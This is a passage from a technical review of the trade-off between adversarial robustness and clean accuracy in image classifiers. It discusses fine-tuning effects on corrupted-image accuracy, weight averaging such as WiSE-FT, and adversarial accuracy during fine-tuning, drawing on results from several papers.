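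More training data can't overcome this limit, because it applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution. But the theorem assumes that the strong feature is sometimes wrong and that the attacker's budget is large enough to make the weak features of one class look like those of the other.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the same two kinds of feature in real images. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels of ±1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted change:

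$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]\ge\rho>0\qquad\text{robustly useful: } \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma>0$$

They call a feature non-robust if it is useful but its correlation disappears or reverses under attack. In the example above, the attack lowers the first feature's correlation from 0.90 to 0.84 and each weak feature's from 0.03 to −0.03.

To test whether real images have useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary network put it in a different category, then relabelled it with that category. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with pictures of dogs called cats. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on normal, correctly labelled images. It got 63.3% right when they had chosen the new categories at random, and 43.7% when they had used a fixed rule,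 which made everything visible in the pictures point to a wrong answer. Guessing would get 10% right, so the small changes must have carried real information about the categories.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and got 62.0% and 33.4%. They also found that non-robust features don't explain every attack. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights, and measured how much each successful attack on the original changed the copies' combined prediction. Attacks that barely changed it had exploited a quirk of one network, and the paper calls these attacks adversarial bugs. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, bugs made up between 23% and 64% of the successful attacks at a budget of 1/255, depending on the cut-off, and at most 0.2% at 8/255.

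Removing bugs may make a model more robust without reducing its clean accuracy. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. In Crawford and colleagues' tests, it raised accuracy under attack at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%, apparently by removing bugs, and earlier work had found that it improved robustness without reducing clean accuracy. At 8/255, however, accuracy under attack was only 0.6%. Li and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models at 1/255, so some of the vulnerability they measured may have come from bugs rather than from useful features.

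Non-robust features don't make a trade-off inevitable either. Ilyas and colleagues describe a dataset on which ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training produces one with perfect accuracy and robustness.

### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the mistakes a classifier makes under attack into two parts:

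$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}$$

Robust error is 100% minus adversarial accuracy, and natural error is 100% minus clean accuracy. Boundary error is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly but would label differently after some change within the attacker's budget. The table splits robust error into natural and boundary error for two CIFAR-10 networks from Tsipras and colleagues, at a budget of 8/255.

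| Training | Natural error (%) | Boundary error (%) | Robust error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.80 | 92.20 | 100.00 |
| Adversarial | 20.43 | 37.64 | 58.07 |

Adversarial training added 12.6 points of natural error and removed 54.6 points of boundary error.

The equation holds for every classifier, so it doesn't imply that one error must rise when the other falls. Zhang and colleagues give an example where lowering one error does raise the other. They divide a line into strips as wide as the attacker's budget, with labels that alternate from strip to strip. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has no natural error, but an attacker can move any point into a neighbouring strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere has a natural error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because no attack can change its answer.

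They designed the TRADES loss to control the two errors separately. For a binary classifier with score f and a loss function φ, it is

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\left[\phi\left(f(x)\,y\right)+\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\left(f(x)\,f(x')/\lambda\right)\right]$$

The first term targets natural error, and the second, which doesn't use the label, targets boundary error. In the example, a very large λ leads to the classifier that follows the strips, and a very small λ leads to the one that always gives the same answer.

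### How far apart real classes are

If photographs of cats and dogs were as close together as those strips, a trade-off would be unavoidable. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each training image to the closest one with a different label in four datasets, using the ℓ∞ norm and pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet categories into broad kinds of animal. The last column is calculated from their figures.

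| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between classes | Half the distance, divided by the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 18 |

Any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by at least 54 out of 255 levels in at least one pixel value. The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures exclude a few duplicated or very noisy images.

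Yang and colleagues then proved that a perfect classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart and the attacker's budget is at most r. It chooses the class that contains the closest possible image:

$$g(x)=\arg\min_i\;\text{dist}\left(x,\mathcal{X}^{(i)}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ is the set of all possible images of class i. A clean image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. If an attacker moves it by less than r, it is still closer to its own class than to any other. The two classes in the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues overlap, so they don't have this separation. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off isn't intrinsic to image classification.

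Their argument leaves a large practical problem, because using the rule would require every possible image of a cat, not just a few thousand examples. And the distances show only that a sample contains no near-duplicates with different labels. Sufficiently different images would pass the same test even with random labels, which nobody could learn to predict.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) gives an example in which a robust classifier exists but can't be learned from a modest sample. In its datasets, the sign of one fragile feature always gives the label, so a linear classifier can easily learn to be accurate. The other features also determine the label, and an attacker can't disguise them, but the rule is arbitrary, with a separate answer for each combination of features. With 30 two-valued features, there are over a billion combinations, and a modest sample covers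 only a small fraction of them.

The disagreement is partly about what human vision proves. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, argue that people are accurate and robust classifiers, because changes too small for them to notice don't affect their answers. Tsipras and colleagues had pointed out that models beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use fragile features that people ignore. Human vision therefore shows that a classifier can be robust and as accurate as people, but it doesn't show whether a robust classifier can match the extra accuracy that models may get from fragile features.

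### The effect of limited data

Raghunathan and colleagues showed that adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy even when the best possible model makes no errors on clean or adversarial inputs. Suppose the true output is a weighted sum of two features, with weights of 1 and 0, and the training data contain no information about either weight. A standard method chooses the smallest weights that fit the data, which are 0 and 0. Adding a correctly labelled training example in which both features equal 1 forces the weights to sum to 1, and the smallest weights that do so are 0.5 and 0.5.

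The extra example moves the first weight closer to its true value but the second further away. If the second feature varies five times as much as the first across test examples, the mean squared error rises from 1 × 1² = 1 to 1 × 0.5² + 5 × 0.5² = 1.5, even though the extra example's label was correct. With one more suitable example, the model would learn both weights exactly and have no error, so the increase in error in this case comes from having too little data.

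Networks show a similar pattern. Yang and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that reached a clean accuracy of 99.8% on the training images and 83.5% on new ones. Its adversarial accuracy was 93.5% on the training images and 43.5% on new ones. The network fit the training images on both measures at once, but its adversarial accuracy fell by more than half on new images.

Robust self-training adds unlabelled images to the training data. An ordinary model trained on the labelled images predicts labels for the unlabelled ones, and a second model then trains adversarially on both sets. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this completely removes the trade-off for linear regression with no noise and unlimited unlabelled data. They also tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images, against a 20-step attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

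| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy (%) | Adversarial accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial | No | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Robust self-training | Yes | 91.8 | 58.5 |

The extra images reduced the loss of clean accuracy from 7.9 points to 4.6, when each adversarially trained model is compared with an ordinary one trained on the same data.

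It isn't clear whether still more data would close the rest of the gap. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training narrowed as they added labelled CIFAR-10 images. But Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when training images were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it when there were more. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) proves that extra data can widen the gap in some settings. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) offers a way to reconcile these results. As the data grow, the gap first widens and then closes if the attacker is weak, but it never closes if the attacker is strong enough to change the true label.

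### Methods that lose less accuracy

If a change to training raises both clean and adversarial accuracy, the earlier model can't have been at the limit of what is possible. Yang and colleagues raised both by adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. With TRADES on SVHN, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and adversarial accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. It helped less on CIFAR-10, where the most robust TRADES model gained 3.7 points of adversarial accuracy but only 0.2 points of clean accuracy. That model's clean accuracy remained about 9 points below that of ordinary training.

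Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, found that some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training may bring no gain in robustness. They trained a CIFAR-10 network against perturbations of up to 8/255 and picked out the training images whose predicted class an attack could change with perturbations a tenth that size. Weakening the attacks on these images during training hardly changed the network's robustness, and it improved clean accuracy when the attack strength was chosen appropriately. Weakening the attacks on the remaining images made the network much less robust.

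Their explanation is that full-strength attacks on images near the boundary make the boundary more complicated without helping the network generalise. Their method uses weaker attacks on these images and adds a second penalty. It makes two altered copies of each image, attacks both, and blends the results. The penalty applies when the network's prediction for this blend differs from the blend of its predictions for the two unattacked copies. They report a better trade-off than 14 related methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

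That improves the trade-off but doesn't show that robustness no longer reduces clean accuracy. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (October 2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle. It lists several other recent approaches, such as giving some images more weight or changing the training labels.

### A toy model of fine-tuning

Li and colleagues extended the one-strong-feature model to fine-tuning. Their pretrained classifier gives each of the d weak features a weight of 1/d. Fine-tuning adds another 1/d to k of these weights, so k = d means full fine-tuning. They calculate that a clean accuracy of 99% requires

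$$\eta\ge\frac{2.33}{\sqrt{k+d}}$$

A larger k lowers the required η. Li and colleagues infer that full fine-tuning makes a model more vulnerable by letting it reach high accuracy with weaker features.

The formula contains a mistake in the variance. An updated feature enters the sum twice, but with the same value both times, so its noise doubles instead of partly cancelling. Its weight is 2/d, and it contributes 4/d² to the variance. The other d − k features contribute 1/d² each. The total is

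$$\frac{4k+(d-k)}{d^2}=\frac{d+3k}{d^2}$$

Li and colleagues have (d + k)/d². The corrected condition is

$$\eta\ge\frac{2.33\sqrt{d+3k}}{d+k}$$

The table compares the two for d = 10,000.

| Updated weights (k) | Required η, published formula | Required η, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0233 | 0.0233 |
| 3,333 | 0.0202 | 0.0247 |
| 10,000 | 0.0165 | 0.0233 |

When k = d, fine-tuning doubles every weight. This doubles the score without changing its sign, so the classifier labels every image, clean or attacked, as it did before fine-tuning, and so it can't be more vulnerable. Between the two extremes, the required η rises by at most 6%, which is the opposite of the published trend.

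The published formula would be right if fine-tuning brought in k new weak features that the pretrained classifier had ignored. That assumption may be closer to what Li and colleagues had in mind, since they suggest that models pick up fragile features from the new task. But their toy model also can't represent a shift from robust features to fragile ones, because both the pretrained weights and the update give the strong feature a weight of zero. The prediction that tasks with fewer weak features need stronger ones still holds after the correction. The claim that updating more weights makes a classifier more vulnerable has to rest on their experiments, which don't depend on the formula.

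### The measured cost

Papers on adversarial training usually report a model's clean accuracy without giving the same network's clean accuracy after ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects this comparison for 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench. The table gives the averages, with adversarial accuracy measured by AutoAttack.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Clean accuracy (%) | Adversarial accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy gap, all matches (points) | Gap, exact matches only (points) |
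|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

The average gap ranges from 3.5 to 17.5 points. But Bunzel couldn't find a published result for every network, and for 94 of the 184 matched models used a related network as a proxy. At least one of the CIFAR-100 proxies looks wrong. The most robust model there has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, and Bunzel puts it 20.21 points below its proxy. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is the accuracy that Bunzel gives for the same proxy network on CIFAR-10. The exact matches are safer for CIFAR-100, although there are only 10 of them. (Some captions in *VanillaBench* also contradict its tables. One caption puts the highest clean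 accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model at 64%, well below the average in the table.)

Even exact matches don't isolate the effect of adversarial training. About a quarter of the models on the two ℓ∞ CIFAR benchmarks used additional training data, which may have raised their clean accuracy. For many ImageNet networks, Bunzel took the baseline from an older training recipe although a better one was available. Both could make the loss of clean accuracy look smaller than it is. They may also help explain why one ImageNet model beats its exact match by 0.39 points.

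The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, though newer network designs may account for some of the gain. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the ℓ∞ budget now has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and an adversarial accuracy of 75.3%, while the best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison has a clean accuracy of 99.5%.

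## Does ordinary fine-tuning keep accuracy on corrupted images?

In the experiments below, full fine-tuning usually lowers accuracy on corrupted images by a few points, and with a badly chosen optimiser and learning rate it can remove most of that accuracy. These losses are surprising because models with higher clean accuracy tend to do better on corrupted images too, even though adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy.

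### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that models' in-distribution accuracy correlated strongly with their accuracy under distribution shift on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs. This held across network designs, training settings, amounts of training data and lengths of training. According to *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021), Taori and colleagues had earlier tested 204 ImageNet models and found that only a handful had any effective robustness, meaning accuracy under shift beyond what their clean accuracy predicted. Most of the models that clearly did were trained on far more data than ImageNet contains.

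The points fall on a straight line only after rescaling. Andreassen and colleagues convert each accuracy a to

$$\text{logit}(a)=\log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

and fit the line to the converted values. Suppose a shift lowers every model's logit by 1. A model with 90% clean accuracy would then score 76.8% on the shifted images, and one with 95% would score 87.5%. Five points of clean accuracy would be worth almost eleven under shift.

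Accuracy on corrupted images follows the line less reliably. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, and for Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images. In their theory, the strength of the correlation depends on how the shift changes the data's covariance, which describes how pixel values vary together. Noise changes the covariance by making neighbouring pixels less alike, and blur changes it by making them more alike.

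Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) tested three ImageNet classifiers that show how large the departure can be, in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*. ImageNetV2 is a second test set, collected by following ImageNet's original procedure. AugReg is a training recipe that combines data augmentation with regularisation. ImageNet-21K is a larger version of ImageNet with 14 million images.

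| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 69.5 | 46.6 |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware minimisation | 80.2 | 68.2 | 54.6 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet-21K and AugReg | 80.7 | 69.0 | 60.5 |

The models are within 0.5 points of each other on clean images and 1.3 points on ImageNetV2, but 13.9 points apart on ImageNet-C. AugReg probably accounts for some of the ImageNet-C gap, because it changes the brightness and contrast of training images, and both changes are ImageNet-C corruptions. The network designs also differ. For these models, clean accuracy predicts the ImageNetV2 scores fairly well, but not the ImageNet-C scores.

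### Effective robustness fades during fine-tuning

Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and measured effective robustness after every pass through the training data. The models started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, ImageNet-21K or JFT, a Google collection of 300 million images. Effective robustness rose early in fine-tuning, peaked, then faded as the models converged. Networks that started from random weights never had much of it.

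Peak effective robustness was higher for larger networks, for larger and more varied pretraining data, and for harder fine-tuning examples. At their peak, the pretrained models correctly classified 10% of the examples that every standard model in the comparison got wrong. Changing the learning rate or the loss, or training only the last layer, didn't change the basic pattern. The researchers tried several ways of keeping the advantage, but none preserved high effective robustness at high clean accuracy.

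The models' accuracy on shifted images kept rising even as their effective robustness shrank. By the end, they were about as accurate on shifted images as other models with the same clean accuracy.

Andreassen and colleagues tested only natural shifts: CIFAR-10.1 (a new test set for CIFAR-10), ImageNetV2, ObjectNet (household objects in unusual positions and settings) and ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures, toys and other renditions). The advantage disappeared on ImageNetV2, but some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. They left out synthetic corruptions because several methods that help with corruptions don't help with natural shifts. Their results are therefore a reason to suspect that fine-tuning weakens robustness to corruption, but not direct evidence of it.

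### Fine-tuning on one dataset and testing on seven others

Hwang and colleagues built a benchmark, ImageNet-RIB, that does include corruptions. It uses eight datasets with ImageNet's categories:

- ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R
- ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that a ResNet-50 finds difficult
- ImageNet-Sketch, which contains black-and-white sketches
- ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing, which are computer-made versions of ImageNet's validation photographs
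- ImageNet-C

They take a model that can already classify ImageNet, fine-tune it on one of the eight datasets, and test it on the other seven. They then start again from the original model with the next dataset. If $A_i^{(j)}$ is the accuracy on dataset j after fine-tuning on dataset i, the robustness improvement is

$$RI_i=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{j\neq i}\left(A_i^{(j)}-A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}\right)$$

The mean of the eight scores covers 56 comparisons. It is a form of relative robustness, so a positive value means the model became more accurate on datasets it hadn't trained on.

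The table gives this mean, in percentage points, for three versions of ViT-B/16. The first two were trained on ImageNet and ImageNet-21K with AugReg. The third was trained to match images with captions from LAION-2B, a collection of two billion images, and then trained on ImageNet.

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-21K | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1.3 | −5.5 | −38.1 |
| Linear probing | 0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 |
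| LP+FT | 2.3 | −2.6 | −37.1 |
| LoRA | 0.9 | −2.1 | −3.6 |
| EWC | 2.8 | 0.6 | −12.5 |
| LwF | 3.1 | −1.0 | −33.9 |
| WiSE-FT | 3.6 | 1.7 | −21.6 |
| Model soup | 3.9 | 2.2 | −17.9 |

EWC penalises changes to weights that mattered for the earlier task, and LwF penalises changes to the model's earlier outputs. WiSE-FT averages the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned models. The model soup averages the weights of the pretrained model and the models trained with full fine-tuning, EWC and LwF. Hwang and colleagues also tried visual prompting, which leaves the network unchanged and trains a pattern that is added to every image. Visual prompting lowered the ImageNet model's score by 4.5 points.

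The 1.3-point mean gain for full fine-tuning is weaker evidence than it looks, because about four fifths of it comes from two comparisons. ImageNet-C, ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing all use the same validation photographs. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned the ImageNet model on ImageNet-C, its accuracy rose by 26.0 points on the cartoons and 31.1 on the drawings, but fell on all five other datasets. Its accuracy on the original validation photographs reached 99.8%, so it had largely memorised them. Without the cartoon and drawing comparisons, the mean gain falls to about 0.3 points for full fine-tuning, but is still about 3.1 for WiSE-FT.

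The result also depends on the measure. In a version of the experiment that held back some images for validation, full fine-tuning of the ImageNet model had a relative gain of 2.8 points but an effective robustness of −17.6. Some of the negative score comes from the benchmark's design. For instance, ImageNet-R has only 200 of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet-Sketch, so fine-tuning on ImageNet-R includes no images from the other 800.

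### The ImageNet-C results

ImageNet-C is the only one of the eight datasets that consists of common corruptions. The ImageNet model started with an accuracy of 56.0% on it. Full fine-tuning on one of the other seven datasets lowered this by an average of 2.2 points, to 53.8%, even though the model's average over the whole suite rose. Fine-tuning on ImageNetV2 raised ImageNet-C accuracy by 1.4 points, and fine-tuning on the drawings left it unchanged. The other five datasets lowered it by 2.2 to 4.7 points.

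Gains on pictures in other styles hid this loss. For example, fine-tuning on sketches raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by 21.1 points but lowered it on ImageNet-C by 2.2 points. Hwang and colleagues note that ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch share some images, so the gain may be partly memorisation.

The losses were larger for the ImageNet-21K model, which started at 66.5% on ImageNet-C. The next table averages its results over five fine-tuning datasets, leaving out the cartoons and drawings because of the shared photographs. The second column shows accuracy on the images used for fine-tuning, which was 53.1% beforehand.

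| Method | Accuracy on the fine-tuning images (%) | Change on clean ImageNet photographs | Change on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 99.6 | −8.1 | −9.3 |
| LP+FT | 99.6 | −5.3 | −5.7 |
| Linear probing | 94.5 | −2.3 | −1.8 |
| LoRA | 61.5 | −0.2 | +0.7 |
| WiSE-FT | 93.3 | −1.4 | −0.1 |
| Model soup | 95.5 | −1.1 | +0.2 |

After full fine-tuning, this model lost nearly as much accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs as on corrupted ones. The ImageNet model lost an average of 5.0 points on clean photographs and 2.2 on corrupted ones across the same five datasets. Most of the damage therefore looks like general forgetting of ImageNet rather than a particular weakness to noise or blur.

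LoRA kept its accuracy on ImageNet-C partly because it learned so little. A model without fine-tuning would also have kept all of its accuracy. WiSE-FT and the model soup are more impressive because they fitted most of the new images and lost almost nothing on ImageNet-C. On this model, they appear to gain 0.6 and 1.0 points when the cartoons and drawings are included, but that gain probably comes from the shared photographs. On the ImageNet model, they gained about 2 points even without the cartoons and drawings.

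### Models pretrained on billions of images

The LAION-2B model had the highest average accuracy before fine-tuning and lost the most. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 63.0% to between 8.5% and 32.6%, depending on the fine-tuning dataset.

Accuracy on corrupted images also fell when Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ImageNet's ordinary validation photographs, so unusual image styles weren't the cause. The fine-tuned model classified 99.9% of these photographs correctly but only 41.8% of their ImageNet-C versions, 21.2 points lower than before fine-tuning. The same procedure raised the ImageNet model's score on ImageNet-C by 3.5 points.

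A CLIP model pretrained on LAION-2B lost more accuracy when Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned it on smaller subsets of ImageNet. In one comparison of smaller CLIP models, losses were larger after pretraining on more data. The average change was −7.3 points after pretraining on 100 million images, −23.8 after 400 million and −33.0 after two billion.

Hwang and colleagues found a similar result when they fine-tuned CLIP models on photographs of 196 types of car and then tested them on ImageNet's categories again. The accuracy of the model pretrained on two billion images fell from 41.6% to 2.9% on ImageNet-C, and from 66.6% to 6.8% on clean ImageNet photographs. The model pretrained on 100 million images fell from 27.3% to 20.8% on ImageNet-C. These tests measure how much accuracy a model keeps on corrupted ImageNet photographs, so they don't show how well it recognises corrupted images from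 its new task, such as a car in fog.

The size of the collapse depends heavily on the training settings. The main experiments used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001. When Hwang and colleagues switched to the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B model's average loss fell from 38.1 points to 4.8, and the model still fitted 99.7% of the fine-tuning images. The lower learning rate doesn't fully explain the improvement, because lowering it under the original optimiser mostly delayed the forgetting. AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 produced a larger loss than the original settings, at 56.1 points.

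Hwang and colleagues point out that even with the gentler settings, the models pretrained on the largest datasets lose the most accuracy. But they don't end up with the lowest accuracy. Adding each model's average change to its starting accuracy gives the following averages over the eight datasets. "OpenAI" is a model pretrained on OpenAI's private collection of 400 million images.

| Pretraining | Before fine-tuning (%) | After, original settings (%) | After, AdamW at 0.00001 (%) |
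|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 42.7 | 44.0 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet-21K | 57.8 | 52.3 | 55.6 |
| OpenAI | 60.6 | 22.6 | 54.9 |
| LAION-2B | 61.5 | 23.4 | 56.7 |

With the original settings, the LAION-2B model is a poor choice. With the gentler ones, it is the best of the four, though only 1.1 points ahead of the ImageNet-21K model. The risk the paper links to large pretraining datasets therefore depends partly on the optimiser and learning rate. These scores are averages over the whole suite, so they don't show how much of the lost ImageNet-C accuracy the gentler settings recovered.

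Nobody has fully explained the collapse. The internal features of the LAION-2B and OpenAI models changed more than those of the other models, especially in one layer of the sixth block. But freezing that layer during fine-tuning increased the loss from 38.1 to 50.1 points.

### Averaging pretrained and fine-tuned weights

WiSE-FT begins with ordinary fine-tuning. It then mixes the new weights with the old ones:

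$$W=\alpha W_{\text{pre}}+(1-\alpha)W_{\text{FT}}$$

The method averages each weight in the pretrained model with its counterpart in the fine-tuned model, so the two must have the same architecture. α sets the pretrained model's share of the average, from 0 (the fine-tuned model alone) to 1 (the pretrained model alone). The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than either original.

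It isn't obvious that averaging weights should work, since the average of two good sets of weights could easily be a bad one. In the simplest case, a linear classifier, the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, so averaging the weights is the same as averaging the scores. In this invented example, each number is a margin, and a positive margin means a correct answer.

| Image | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Average (α = 0.5) |
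|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image from the new task | −0.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Foggy image | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Noisy image | 0.5 | −4.5 | −2.0 |

The average gets the first two images right, although each original model gets one of them wrong. This happens because each model is only slightly wrong where the other is clearly right. Any α between 0.25 and 0.83 would get both right. Fine-tuning has made the model badly wrong about the noisy image, so the average would need an α above 0.9 to get that image right, and it would then get the clean image wrong again.

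A deep network's scores aren't linear in its weights, but they are approximately linear over small changes. If fine-tuning has moved the weights only a short distance, and f is the network's score for some image, then

$$f(W)\approx f(W_{\text{pre}})+(1-\alpha)\left[f(W_{\text{FT}})-f(W_{\text{pre}})\right]=\alpha f(W_{\text{pre}})+(1-\alpha)f(W_{\text{FT}})$$

Averaging the weights is then roughly the same as averaging the two models' scores, as in the linear case. The approximation gets worse as fine-tuning moves the weights further, and the averaged network may then behave like neither original.

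This may help explain the results for different pretrained models. Hwang and colleagues used α = 0.5 in their main comparison and then tried values from 0.1 to 0.9. The best value was 0.4 for the ImageNet model, 0.7 for the ImageNet-21K model and 0.9 for the LAION-2B model. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.9 cut the LAION-2B model's average loss from 21.6 points to 2.4. But a mixture that is nine tenths pretrained weights may have learned little about the new task. Hwang and colleagues also chose these values using the test results, which biases the scores in the method's favor. An engineer would have to choose α on separate validation images, including some corrupted ones.

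Wortsman and colleagues introduced WiSE-FT and model soups in two papers in 2022. For WiSE-FT, they averaged CLIP's weights from before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet, which made it more robust to distribution shifts. For model soups, they averaged the weights of several trained models, which improved accuracy both in and out of distribution. The soup in ImageNet-RIB also averages several models, but the pretrained model makes up a quarter of the average, and two of the other three models come from methods designed to limit forgetting.

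Averaging can still lose some of what the model learned in fine-tuning. Across the five datasets that don't reuse the validation photographs, full fine-tuning raised the ImageNet model's accuracy on its fine-tuning images from 36.1% to 97.2%, while WiSE-FT reached only 66.8%. The real loss is probably smaller than this gap, because a model can score highly on its training images by memorising them.

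### Corrupted medical images

ImageNet-RIB tests every fine-tuned model on corrupted ImageNet photographs. Someone who adapts a model to a new task will usually care more about corrupted images from that task. Trivedi and colleagues used such images to compare LP, FT and LP+FT. In *MoPET*, Doerrich, Würtinger and colleagues (2026) adapted three pretrained backbones to 12 sets of medical images, including X-rays, ultrasound scans and microscope images. They trained on clean images and tested on MedMNIST-C, which applies corruptions suited to each type of image.

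The backbones were CLIP, DINO and DINOv3. The comparison includes full fine-tuning, LoRA and three other parameter-efficient methods. BOFT changes the pretrained weights through a compact set of rotations, FourierFT represents the change to a weight matrix with a small number of frequencies, and AdaptFormer is a type of adapter. The table gives the drop from clean to corrupted accuracy, in percentage points. The last column is the average clean accuracy minus the DINOv3 drop.

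| Method | Drop, CLIP | Drop, DINO | Drop, DINOv3 | Clean accuracy, DINOv3 (%) | Corruption accuracy, DINOv3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 7.72 | 7.12 | 4.52 | 86.50 | 82.0 |
| LoRA | 6.19 | 6.14 | 5.02 | 88.97 | 84.0 |
| BOFT | 7.08 | 6.77 | 6.51 | 88.62 | 82.1 |
| FourierFT | 9.65 | 8.20 | 6.59 | 86.72 | 80.1 |
| AdaptFormer | 14.83 | 19.94 | 29.91 | 79.82 | 49.9 |

The smallest and largest drops both occur with DINOv3. It is the most robust backbone for four of the methods and by far the least robust for AdaptFormer, so an engineer can't assume that a backbone and an adaptation method chosen separately will be robust together.

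A model can also lose more accuracy than another on corrupted images and still classify more of them correctly. With DINOv3, LoRA lost half a point more than full fine-tuning, but its clean accuracy was 2.5 points higher, so its accuracy on corrupted images was still about 2 points higher. LoRA had the highest accuracy on corrupted images with the other two backbones as well.

Doerrich and colleagues left some test images uncorrupted and gave each of the others one random corruption at a random severity, so the drops are smaller than they would be if every image were corrupted. The random choices were the same for every method, which makes the comparison fairer. However, the parameter-efficient methods used a learning rate of 0.001, while full fine-tuning of DINOv3 used 0.0001. The optimiser and learning rate changed the LAION-2B results considerably, so some of the difference between 4.52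 and 29.91 points may come from the training settings. AdaptFormer's low clean accuracy on DINOv3 also suggests that its settings may not have suited that backbone.

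## What happens to adversarial accuracy during ordinary fine-tuning?

Adversarial accuracy usually rises briefly during ordinary fine-tuning, then falls while clean accuracy is still improving. Li and colleagues found this by attacking their models throughout training instead of only at the end. They fine-tuned 231 models, all starting from a ViT-Base pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and measured adversarial accuracy about 2,100 times. None was adversarially trained. They used 15-step PGD attacks with a budget of 1/255, and the datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-256, CUB-200 birds and Stanford Dogs.

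### A peak near step 400

Li and colleagues report that adversarial accuracy rose and then fell during fine-tuning with all seven methods they tried. On Caltech-256, with BitFit, LoRA, adapters and full fine-tuning, it climbed to about 25% near step 400 and then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps.

The rise is weak evidence that the model was becoming more robust, because both accuracies start near zero. The new output layer has random weights, so the model begins by guessing among 256 categories. The share of correct answers that survive the attack is more informative. At the peak, clean accuracy was at most about 90%, so this share was at least 25/90, or 28%. By the end it was about 10/90, or 11%. The model therefore became easier to fool after step 400, and it may have been getting easier to fool from the start.

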